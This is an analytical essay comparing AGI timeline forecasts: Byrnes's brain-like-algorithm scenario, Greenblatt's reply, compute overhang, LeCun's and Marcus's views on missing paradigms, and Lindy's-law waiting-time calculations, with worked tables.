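In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as more or less a single learning algorithm, built from about 100 million similar units and random at the start of life. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. He concludes that a fairly simple method can learn almost anything, and that nobody yet knows how it works.

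He next claims that language models don't use this method. He expects, for example, that they will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, even with more reinforcement learning and better supporting software. He says he won't argue for this claim in the essay, though most of his conclusion depends on it, because if language models reach superintelligence (AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) first, an undiscovered rival hardly affects when it arrives.

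Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who play with toy models and publish their results online, so a small group could make it. He answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method by pointing out that mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a long-standing $1 million prize. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in lucrative technologies are rare, but lists a few inventions that could have come much earlier, such as wheeled suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis is the better comparison, because people have been looking hard for better learning methods for decades. But a short genome only limits how long a description of the method needs to be, not how long it takes to find the method, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

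Byrnes guesses that AI with human ability and speed will need about one consumer gaming GPU, even for training. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his estimate comes to 2 × 10^22, which is less than GPT-3 used in 2020 and a fiftieth of the lowest anchor in Cotra's forecast. He bases the estimate mostly on his opinions about what the brain computes. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. The objection is serious if an AI must store a number for every connection, but nobody knows whether it must.

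Finally, Byrnes expects that once the new method does something impressive that language models can't, superintelligence will take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper estimate for the calendar time. At the lower end, a single training run could go from the first impressive result to superintelligence within a week.

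He expects so little work to remain because language models and brains learn differently. A language model imitates human text, which quickly makes it useful but gives it little guidance on how to go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with Go, so most of the difficulty would come before it was any use. Its developers could then give it more neurons, run it faster or make copies. Byrnes thinks the jump could be even shorter if AI improved its own design, but the jump doesn't require this.

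Byrnes usually estimates that the new method will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", which from mid-2025 means 2030 to 2050. To support the early end of that range, he points out that language models went from nothing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, even though their developers had to build huge data centres and train many engineers along the way. He doubts the method will come sooner because of where he thinks the research stands, but says that nobody really knows. His dates are no earlier than those of many forecasters who extrapolate compute. He differs from them mainly in expecting little warning.

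### Why a later discovery makes a sharper jump

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, had already explained why a missing idea could lead to a sudden jump. They examined an argument from Moravec and others that cheap hardware would soon match the brain, that software would follow within about two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060.

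Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), questions whether better hardware leads to better software. Hardware capacity had risen a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in AI. Better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and some other tasks, but better software often produced larger jumps. Sandberg suggested that some research has to happen in sequence, because an experiment can't build on results that don't exist yet, so 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten years.

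If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left over for extra copies or a larger version, so further progress will depend on getting more hardware. If the limit is a missing idea, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for it. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a much larger or faster system. Sandberg called this surplus of computing power a "hardware overhang", an older name for compute overhang. He concluded that AI should take off fairly gradually if it arrives early, and that it is hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth transition.

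This conclusion has held up better than the evidence about hardware. AI has improved enormously with compute since 2010, which weakens the case that ideas are the main limit. But the conclusion is only about what would follow if ideas were the main limit. The rapid scaling of reasoning models was a small example of that outcome.

An overhang also requires existing hardware to suit the new method. Hooker's example of capsule networks, which ran badly on GPUs, suggests that a brain-like algorithm might run badly on them too. Byrnes replies that researchers are already working on running such algorithms efficiently on ordinary chips, and will have made a lot of progress before the results impress anyone. He expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AIs as capable and fast as people almost as soon as the first one exists.

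### Greenblatt expects a weaker version first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes. He accepts that a very different method might replace language models, but expects researchers to build a weak version of it before a strong one. They might combine it with language models at first, so its benefits would add to existing trends. He also thinks somebody with a large cluster would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

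A simple method can still take years to develop. Greenblatt thinks a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of modern language models, but getting from the first language models to today's took years. He imagines that the first brain-like system to match top experts might need 1,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Researchers would then have to make it more efficient, which he expects to take a while.

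He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to improve from the level of weak players to that of the best. Even for AlphaZero, he estimates that going from a skilled player to far beyond any human took 30 to 300 times more compute. He puts this gap at about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations at the level of top humans. At that rate, crossing the same gap would require almost 40,000 times more compute, which would take between six and seven years if compute grew fivefold a year.

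How much time this adds depends on how much hardware is already available. The table compares the largest affordable training run with Byrnes's requirement of 2 × 10^22 FLOP and with the 3 × 10^26 FLOP required for Greenblatt's inefficient first version, which is 1,000 times a rough estimate of the computation in a human lifetime. As in the earlier calculation for Erdil and Besiroglu, training compute starts at 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and grows fivefold a year until 2030, then 1.3-fold a year.

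| Year of discovery | Largest training run (FLOP) | Overhang with Byrnes's requirement | Overhang with Greenblatt's first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^26 | 5,000 times | None |
| 2030 | 3 × 10^29 | 16 million times | 1,000 times |
| 2040 | 4 × 10^30 | 200 million times | 14,000 times |
| 2050 | 6 × 10^31 | 3 billion times | 200,000 times |

Nobody in 2025 had enough compute for Greenblatt's first version. If researchers discovered it in 2030, a leading company could immediately use 1,000 times more compute than that version needed, which at Greenblatt's rate is worth 3.6 standard deviations. So his slow phase could be short even if he is right about the inefficient start, and he says that scaling could go quickly if the big data centres still existed. But only the largest companies could do this, which doesn't fit Byrnes's picture of a small group with a few chips.

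The table also shows that later discoveries bring sharper jumps, but that this effect weakens after 2030. The overhang grows about 3,000-fold between 2025 and 2030, but only 190-fold over the following 20 years. If compute growth slows this much, a discovery in 2050 would not be much more abrupt than one in 2040.

### Investment and Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt regards the large investment in AI as evidence against a sudden jump. People who expected gradual progress could predict that earlier systems would attract a lot of money. The sudden view gave little reason to expect this, and Yudkowsky, who held it, had expected little economic effect beforehand. Greenblatt thinks the evidence favours gradual progress by about two to one, which would lower a 50% probability of a sudden jump to 33%, and a 90% probability to 82%.

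Even this modest change may be too large for Byrnes's version of the view. He thinks language models can be useful and profitable without leading to superintelligence, so heavy spending on them is compatible with a later surprise from a different method. The spending counts more against the older version, in which AI has little economic importance until the jump.

| Event | Greenblatt's probability |
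|---|---|
| A small team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks | 3% |
| A sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
| The same kind of jump at any time before AI is far beyond human ability | 20% |
| Language models are the main route to AGI, if AGI arrives before 2035 | 65% |

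Greenblatt's 3% estimate is conditional on no better-resourced group having already built powerful AI and on other groups not deliberately holding back. He says he would raise it slightly if he gave weight to people who disagree with him. He is much less sure of the 65% and could imagine changing it to anything between 30% and 90%.

The two men disagree less than they seem to, because the 3% is for a more extreme event than Byrnes's forecast requires. Byrnes allows up to two years for the transition, and Greenblatt expects roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. Greenblatt's 65% also leaves about a one-in-three chance that AGI before 2035 comes mainly from something other than language models. They disagree more about how much compute the new method will need when it first becomes useful.

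### Byrnes's answers

Byrnes doubts that imitation would make the transition more gradual. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. Byrnes thinks a module that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data. Language models already learn broadly useful skills from such data, so Greenblatt has more evidence on this point.

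Another participant argued that natural selection favors changes that are immediately useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI and then need years to find the rest. Somebody else replied that engineers developed the steam engine in small steps, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

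Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly. He claims only that until a system is nearly complete, it won't do anything impressive that language models can't. He thinks the cortex holds a useful trick that AI researchers are missing, and that they already know about most of the brain's other useful tricks. If researchers get stuck on details after working out the main idea, about 100,000 neuroscience papers should help them.

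This answer protects his view from Greenblatt's objection but makes the view harder to test. Byrnes can count any amount of time researchers spend on weak versions as coming before his 0 to 30 person-years begin. There would be evidence against him only if a new method clearly outperformed language models at something important and then improved slowly.

He also compared language models to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, which were fairly good but used the wrong approach. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports a slower transition, in which language models first automate a substantial share of human work and their successor then overtakes the best humans over a year or two with vast computing resources. Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect. He later examined past progress in language models and said he stood by the essay.

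### A gain that effective compute describes badly

Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's forecast, describes a related possibility in which a new method produces an enormous gain while "effective compute" seems to rise only a little. This puzzled a reader, because effective compute is supposed to rise whenever better algorithms improve capabilities. Davidson answered that how much it rises depends on which method it is measured against.

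He imagines a method for which doubling compute improves capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so

equivalent compute under the old method ∝ (compute under the new method)^10

A tenfold increase under the new method would then match a ten-billion-fold increase under the old one. Davidson thinks such a change could deliver more than ten years of AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2025. It might look like a gain of only about two orders of magnitude when measured with the new method.

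This is an extreme form of the scale-dependence that Gundlach's team found in the Transformer, whose advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. In Davidson's example, the advantage grows by nine orders of magnitude. His forecasting model can't represent this, because it treats better algorithms as a fixed multiplier on compute. An overhang would also matter far more in this example, because even a few spare doublings would be worth decades of progress. Davidson offers the example as an illustration and doesn't claim that anyone has found such a method.

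### Whether cheap compute would lead to the discovery

A breakthrough that needs little compute could still depend partly on compute becoming cheaper. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, rather than Byrnes, made the estimate given earlier that a training run with the computation of a human lifetime would cost about $200,000, falling to $30,000 in five years. A laboratory with $10 million could afford 50 such runs at the first price and more than 300 at the second. If finding the breakthrough takes many such runs, the compute-led view would be partly right even about a brain-like method.

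A sceptic in the same discussion saw no good reason to expect a new method within ten years if language models stall, given how long neuroscientists have studied the brain without finding its algorithm. The sceptic also asked why the relevant amount of compute should be that of a human lifetime rather than that of evolution. The commenter gave both points some weight and put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% if current progress stalls.

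Cheaper compute matters less on Byrnes's own numbers. A run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would cost about $13,000 at the commenter's current price. One per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 would have paid for almost 4,000 such runs. Large companies have therefore had enough compute for years but lacked the right idea or an interest in looking for it. Cheaper chips would mainly let more small groups join the search. If toy models are enough to find the method, as Byrnes believes, even that effect may be small.

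### What would show beforehand

Byrnes expects the world just before superintelligence to look much like today's, but with better chips and cheaper, better and more widespread language models. An early form of the new method might be profitable in robotics. Otherwise it would be a niche subject, like probabilistic programming today, which has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but which most AI researchers ignore. The most informative signs would be technical, such as simulations based on a theory of the cortex starting to learn well, or a small model mastering unfamiliar tasks without imitating people. Many toy models look promising and lead nowhere, so an observer would have trouble picking out the important one.

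Byrnes estimates that the method needs thousands of times less compute than the largest training runs already use, so compute trends would give little warning. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train the system once they knew how. Measures such as time horizons might not give warning either, because they would follow the trend for language models until someone tested the new system, which might already be superhuman by then.

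If Greenblatt is right, there should be more early signs of a breakthrough. Weak versions of the new method would improve existing products, companies would move large clusters over to it, and benchmark trends would probably bend a year or more before superintelligence. The absence of these signs is little evidence for or against Byrnes's view, because he expects a quiet period, and so does someone who thinks no such method exists.

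We can learn more from watching language models, since Byrnes predicts that they will never carry out large projects alone. OpenAI's agents complete a growing share of research tasks alone, which is some evidence against this, though a large project such as building a billion-dollar company takes years. If language models do stall, Sandberg's argument gives a reason to stay concerned, because people would probably stop preparing for AGI after many years of disappointing progress, while the hardware for a sudden jump continued to accumulate.

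## The next breakthrough as a random arrival, and four forecasts compared

Even if forecasters can't predict from compute trends when the next breakthrough will come, they can treat its date as random and estimate how long the wait might be. Scott Alexander did this in May 2026 for people who think AGI requires a new method. The effect of his estimate on a forecast depends on whether they are right, because waiting for a required breakthrough can only delay AGI, while an optional breakthrough can only bring it forward.

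### What LeCun and Marcus think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 and started a company called AMI Labs. In a February 2026 speech reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he called language models a dead end on the way to AGI. He argued that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions and that language models can't do this. He wants to build world models, which learn how the physical world behaves and predict what would follow from each possible action.

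His technical objection is that a language model selects from a limited number of possible next tokens, whereas a camera's next image could differ from the last in countless small ways, most of which don't matter. He therefore thinks methods that generate every detail will fail on video. AMI Labs is developing a design called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). According to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, it filters out useless information and evaluates the outcomes of actions using a simplified picture of the world.

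LeCun also compares a language model's training data with what a small child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives his figures. The public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or up to 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

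If the child and the language model have received about the same amount of data, the amount can't explain why the child understands the physical world better. The kind of data might explain it, but developers can also train existing types of networks on video. The case for a new method therefore rests on LeCun's claim that generating video in detail won't work, and the amounts of data are irrelevant to that claim.

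LeCun has better evidence from robots and cars. In Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he pointed out that no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives a higher figure, the 50 supervised hours its writer had to log for a licence in Florida, but that is still very little. LeCun accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics. In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he says this makes them useful in many areas but won't lead to human-level intelligence "at all".

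His claim about agents has held up less well than his claim about robots. OpenAI's agents complete a growing share of short research tasks on their own, so language models can evidently predict the consequences of their actions well enough for a lot of software work. They may still not predict them well enough for work in the physical world.

LeCun's position was also a little softer in June. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) quotes him as saying that going beyond current systems requires new paradigms, but it also reports that he accepted better language models as a possible path, though "kind of a slow way". If language models can reach AGI, even slowly, a new method could only bring it sooner, and LeCun's view would be closer to the acceleration view than the bottleneck view. He doesn't expect quick results from his own approach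 either. AMI Labs plans to start using its model in industry in 2027, and he told the June audience not to expect "a country of geniuses in a data center next year".

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks neural networks need help from symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules for a program to follow. He proposed such a hybrid in March 2022. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) discusses a November 2026 interview in which he said that companies have been building hybrids since late 2023 by surrounding their models with conventional software. He thinks they don't admit it because they staked their reputations on networks alone, and because a simple story attracts more money.

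Infobae's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose more than 500,000 lines of source code became public by mistake in March 2026. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. This infrastructure manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the task's subject, so its share of the code doesn't measure how much it contributes to the system's ability.

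If Marcus is right that these products are the hybrids he wanted, they are a poor example of a bottleneck. Companies adopted the approach he said was missing less than two years after his article, and progress didn't stop while they worked on it. He could still argue that AGI needs a much deeper combination of the two approaches, but then the recent products aren't evidence that he was right.

### How long the wait might be

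In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how far back the field would have to go to find the right path. He pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree. If AGI and language models both descend from deep learning but AGI doesn't use Transformers, as in LeCun's view, the missing advance is about as large as the Transformer, which is nine years old. If the missing advance is as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the last comparable advance was 16 years ago.

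He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion essay, explains the reasoning with two geysers. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, but one is quite likely if the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago.

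The rule follows from assuming that the visitor arrives at a random moment. Let T be the full interval between two eruptions, or two breakthroughs, and let t be the time since the last one. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. More than x years remain only if T is greater than t + x, which is the same as saying that t/T is less than t/(t + x). Therefore

chance of waiting more than x years = t/(t + x)

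The median wait is x = t, where this chance is one half. The 25th percentile is x = t/3, where the chance of waiting longer is three in four, and the 75th percentile is x = 3t, where it is one in four.

| Size of the missing advance | Years since the last one | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | About 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

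The same formula reproduces a figure in the companion essay. Alexander dates the current era of scaling from 2019, seven years earlier, and gives it a 22% chance, or 2/(7 + 2), of ending within two years.

He points out that the 25th percentiles of three to five years are about as early as the dates given by people who think language models will be enough. So someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm still can't rule it out for the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is a fair conclusion about risk, but it compares the early end of one forecast with the middle of another. On the same numbers, the wait has a 75% chance of being longer, and the median dates are 2035 and 2042.

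### Testing the waiting-time rule

We can't really test Lindy's law against past breakthroughs. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network with more than one layer) in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. The rule's median forecast of the remaining wait would have been too short during the first half of that gap and too long during the second half, and the same would be true of a gap of any length.

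The rule can be very misleading at a particular moment. In 2009 it would have given only a 2% chance of an equally large advance within a year, when by Alexander's dating one was about to arrive. It is safe only if 2026 is an ordinary moment in the present gap, with no special reason to expect a breakthrough soon or late.

Alexander thinks there are reasons to expect a breakthrough sooner than the rule implies. The number of researchers has grown faster in AI than in almost any other field, and AI systems may soon add to that workforce. He accepts that the easiest ideas may be gone, but says that in most fields a growing workforce roughly cancels this out. He therefore treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait.

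That argument counts researchers who may not be looking for a replacement. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI, has said that OpenAI set the field back by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet explains in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet thinks language models have taken funding from other approaches. The size of the delay is a guess, but the mechanism is plausible. If most new researchers work on language models, we can learn little from the whole field's growth about how fast anyone is searching elsewhere.

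The choice of which past advance to use for comparison matters even more. Alexander's list also includes the chain-of-thought methods of 2024, and the rule gives a median wait of two years for another advance of that size, but 59 years for one as large as the multi-layer perceptron. A forecaster can't use Lindy's law to choose between them, because the choice depends on what is wrong with language models.

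### Whether laboratories wait until scaling fails

The wait may not matter if Alexander is right that leading companies will search seriously for a replacement only when scaling fails, and will then need just a few months to find one. In that case, the absence of a replacement today would be weak evidence that finding one is hard.

The search for the next breakthrough has already started even though scaling has not failed, and the search that led to reasoning models apparently began the same way. AMI Labs, for example, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. The news site Transformer found several leading researchers who had left frontier companies to work on alternatives, but little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

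These examples partly support Alexander, because most of this work is happening outside the leading companies. LeCun developed his project inside Meta, but Observer reports that the environment became less favourable to it as the company concentrated on catching up with its competitors. The funding is also comparatively small, with AMI Labs' whole round equal to about 0.14% of what four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

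Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after release, as a possible example. One thought that companies must already be working on every available approach because they are in a race, but agreed that they wouldn't commit all their researchers until scaling failed. Another said a company might not bother yet because each customer would need a separate copy of the model, and the copy would have to start learning again every few months, when the company released a better model. A method that would work could therefore remain undeveloped because it doesn't fit the present business.

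Having several proposals doesn't guarantee that one of them is ready. The idea of world models is decades old, and according to tportal, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived interest in it. In 2025 a variant of Google's Dreamer used imagined futures to work out how to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Ingmar Posner and a team of about ten at Oxford have worked on their own version for four years. This work is encouraging, but nobody has shown that any of these systems could replace language models. Researchers might choose the best candidate within a few months but need far longer to make it work.

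Alexander's companion essay also contains a counterexample. The airspeed record rose as aircraft moved from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, with each new technology replacing one that had reached its limit. The last reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had a good enough economic or political reason to pay for another. AI promises much larger profits than faster aircraft, but a stall would make those profits look less certain just when companies needed money for untested methods. Alexander's estimate of a few months assumes that investors would keep paying.

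### Counting insights instead of years

The Median Group, a research organisation, built a model that assumes AGI needs a series of new ideas. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the model's central assumption that AI advances by accumulating insights, which the group defines as fundamental advances in understanding that improve what machines can do without using more resources. The model tries to separate the effect of insights from the effect of more computing power.

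Alexander's calculation allows for only one missing advance. An invented example shows how much difference a second or third could make. Suppose large insights arrive at random, but at a constant average rate of one every 13 years. The next then has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years.

| Insights still needed | Chance of having them all within 9 years | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
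| 1 | 50% | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 15% | 12 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 3% | 22 years | 35 years |

With each additional breakthrough that AGI needs, the chance of an early date falls much faster than the median date rises, because several breakthroughs in a row would have to arrive unusually early. If AGI needs three advances as large as the Transformer, Alexander's warning about the next few years is much weaker. If it needs many small, frequent insights, their random delays mostly cancel out, and progress looks like a steady trend again.

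With one insight, the 25th percentile and median are close to Alexander's, but long waits are less likely. The chance of waiting more than 27 years is 12.5%, compared with 25% under Lindy's law. Under Lindy's law, the average rate is unknown, so a long wait is also evidence that such breakthroughs are rare.

The Median Group's distinction between insights and resources is useful in principle but hard to apply. The Transformer counts as an insight under the group's definition because it helped even at a fixed amount of compute, but most of its estimated benefit came from later growth in compute. A forecaster who lists it once, as an insight from 2017, cannot represent that growth. The list also would not show which insights depended on experiments that nobody could afford earlier.

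### One gap and four forecasts

To compare the views, suppose AGI needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best systems have now. Nobody knows the true gap, and critics such as LeCun would deny that a number like this describes what is missing. But assuming the same gap for every view shows how much of their disagreement comes from how they treat breakthroughs.

At first, training compute quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute therefore grows 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, and closes the gap of six orders of magnitude in 6/1.08 = 5.6 years.

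Suppose growth in compute drops to a factor of 1.6 a year after year 4, perhaps because investors won't pay for faster growth. By then developers have covered 4 × 1.08 = 4.32 orders of magnitude, and 1.68 remain.

In the **steady trend** forecast, efficiency still triples every year. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 a year, or 0.68 orders of magnitude. The remaining gap of 1.68 orders of magnitude takes 1.68/0.68 = 2.5 years to close, and AGI arrives after 6.5 years in total.

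In the **compute-led** forecast, efficiency growth falls in proportion to compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. Compute growth slows from 4 times a year to 1.6 times, which is 34% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale, so efficiency growth falls from 3 times a year to 3^0.34, or 1.45 times. Effective compute then grows 1.6 × 1.45 = 2.3 times a year, or 0.37 orders of magnitude. The rest of the gap takes 4.6 years to close, and AGI arrives after 8.6 years.

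The second calculation assumes that efficiency growth falls immediately. But researchers would probably still have some unused results from earlier experiments. If the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency instead fell linearly over two years, AGI would arrive after 7.7 years.

In the **bottleneck** forecast, AGI needs both the full amount of effective compute and a breakthrough, so it arrives when the later of the two does. The compute arrives in 6.5 years, the steady-trend date, and the breakthrough arrives at a random time that follows Lindy's law. If the last comparable advance was nine years ago, the chance that the breakthrough arrives within 6.5 years and causes no delay is 6.5/(9 + 6.5) = 42%. Otherwise, AGI is delayed until the breakthrough arrives. The median time to AGI is nine years. If the last advance was 16 years ago, the chance of no delay is 6.5/(16 + 6.5) = 29%, and the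 median is 16 years.

**Acceleration.** AGI arrives on the earlier of the same two dates, assuming the breakthrough closes the whole gap at once. That assumption is plausible only for a very large breakthrough that can use existing hardware, as in a compute overhang. The chance that the breakthrough arrives before the steady trend reaches AGI is again 42% or 29%. Both are below 50%, so the median stays at 6.5 years.

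| View | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Chance of a date before 6.5 years | Chance of a later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Compute-led | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Bottleneck, 9 years since last advance | 6.5 | 9 | 27 | 0% | 58% |
| Bottleneck, 16 years since last advance | 6.5 | 16 | 48 | 0% | 71% |
| Acceleration, 9 years since last advance | 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 42% | 0% |
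| Acceleration, 16 years since last advance | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 29% | 0% |

The steady-trend and compute-led rows look far more certain than they should, because they use fixed growth rates and a fixed gap. A proper forecast would use wide ranges for all of these values.

### Why the median moves in one case and the early tail in the other

Under the bottleneck view, a breakthrough in year 1 brings AGI no sooner than one in year 6, because AGI still has to wait until year 6.5 for the compute. A breakthrough after year 6.5 delays AGI by the difference. The random breakthrough date can therefore only make the forecast later, and it moves the median because the median wait for a breakthrough, nine or 16 years, is longer than 6.5 years.

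Under the acceleration view, an early breakthrough brings AGI forward by years, while a late one makes no difference because ordinary progress has already closed the gap. The median date would move only if the breakthrough were more likely than not to arrive before ordinary progress closed the gap, which under Lindy's law requires the last comparable breakthrough to have come less than 6.5 years ago. The average time to AGI does fall, from 6.5 years to 4.9 or 5.4. A planner who looked only at the median would miss that the acceleration view allows a substantial chance of AGI within three years, whereas the steady trend allows none.

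Few people are sure which view is right, so suppose a forecaster splits their probability between the bottleneck view and the steady trend. With a nine-year comparison, the median stays at 6.5 years until the probability of the bottleneck view exceeds 86%, because even on that view there is a 42% chance of no delay. With a 16-year comparison, the threshold is 70%. So someone who thinks LeCun is probably right should give much more weight to very late dates, but may not need to change the median.

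The forecast also depends on the milestone, because the bottleneck calculation applies only to milestones that need the breakthrough. One reader of Alexander's essay asked why it would matter if AI were ten years away from mastering a few odd tasks when it already beat people at everything else. Another replied that an AI that still needed people to teach and supervise it could automate 90% of intellectual work without being able to improve itself and take over the world. If the second reader is right, the missing breakthrough could delay AGI without delaying most of the effect on jobs.

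### Changing the size of the gap

The next table changes only the gap. Growth rates and the slowdown after year 4 are the same as before.

| Gap in orders of magnitude | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.7 years | 5.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Steady trend | 3.7 years | 6.5 years | 9.4 years |
| Compute-led | 3.7 years | 8.6 years | 14.1 years |
| Median, bottleneck (9 years since last advance) | 9 years | 9 years | 9.4 years |
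| Median, bottleneck (16 years since last advance) | 16 years | 16 years | 16 years |
| Chance that a breakthrough comes first (9 years since last advance) | 29% | 42% | 51% |
| Chance that a breakthrough comes first (16 years since last advance) | 19% | 29% | 37% |

With a gap of four orders of magnitude, developers finish before the slowdown begins, so the steady-trend and compute-led forecasts are identical. Only the bottleneck view gives a much later date. With a gap of eight, the compute-led date is almost five years after the steady-trend date and also later than the median of the bottleneck view with a nine-year comparison. At this larger gap, a breakthrough has a slightly better than even chance of coming before the steady trend closes the gap, so the median under the acceleration view falls from 9.4 years to 9.

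The effect of compute growth therefore depends on how much of the gap remains when growth slows. A missing idea matters most when compute is nearly sufficient. A forecaster who expects AGI within four years can mostly ignore the slowdown but has to be confident that no further idea is needed.

None of these figures includes time for the breakthrough to become useful after it arrives. Alexander notes that five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but thinks most of this time went into scaling up, which companies would no longer need to do. He may be right about the hardware, but nine years of work on Transformers haven't yet produced AGI, and much of that work went into data, training methods and software that a very different method might not be able to reuse.

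If a new method needed five years of development after its discovery, the median times under the bottleneck view would rise from nine and 16 years to 14 and 21 years. With the original gap of six orders of magnitude, the breakthrough would have to arrive within a year and a half to beat the steady trend. The chance of that is 14% with a nine-year comparison and 8% with a 16-year one. The acceleration view therefore depends at least as much on quick development as on early discovery.
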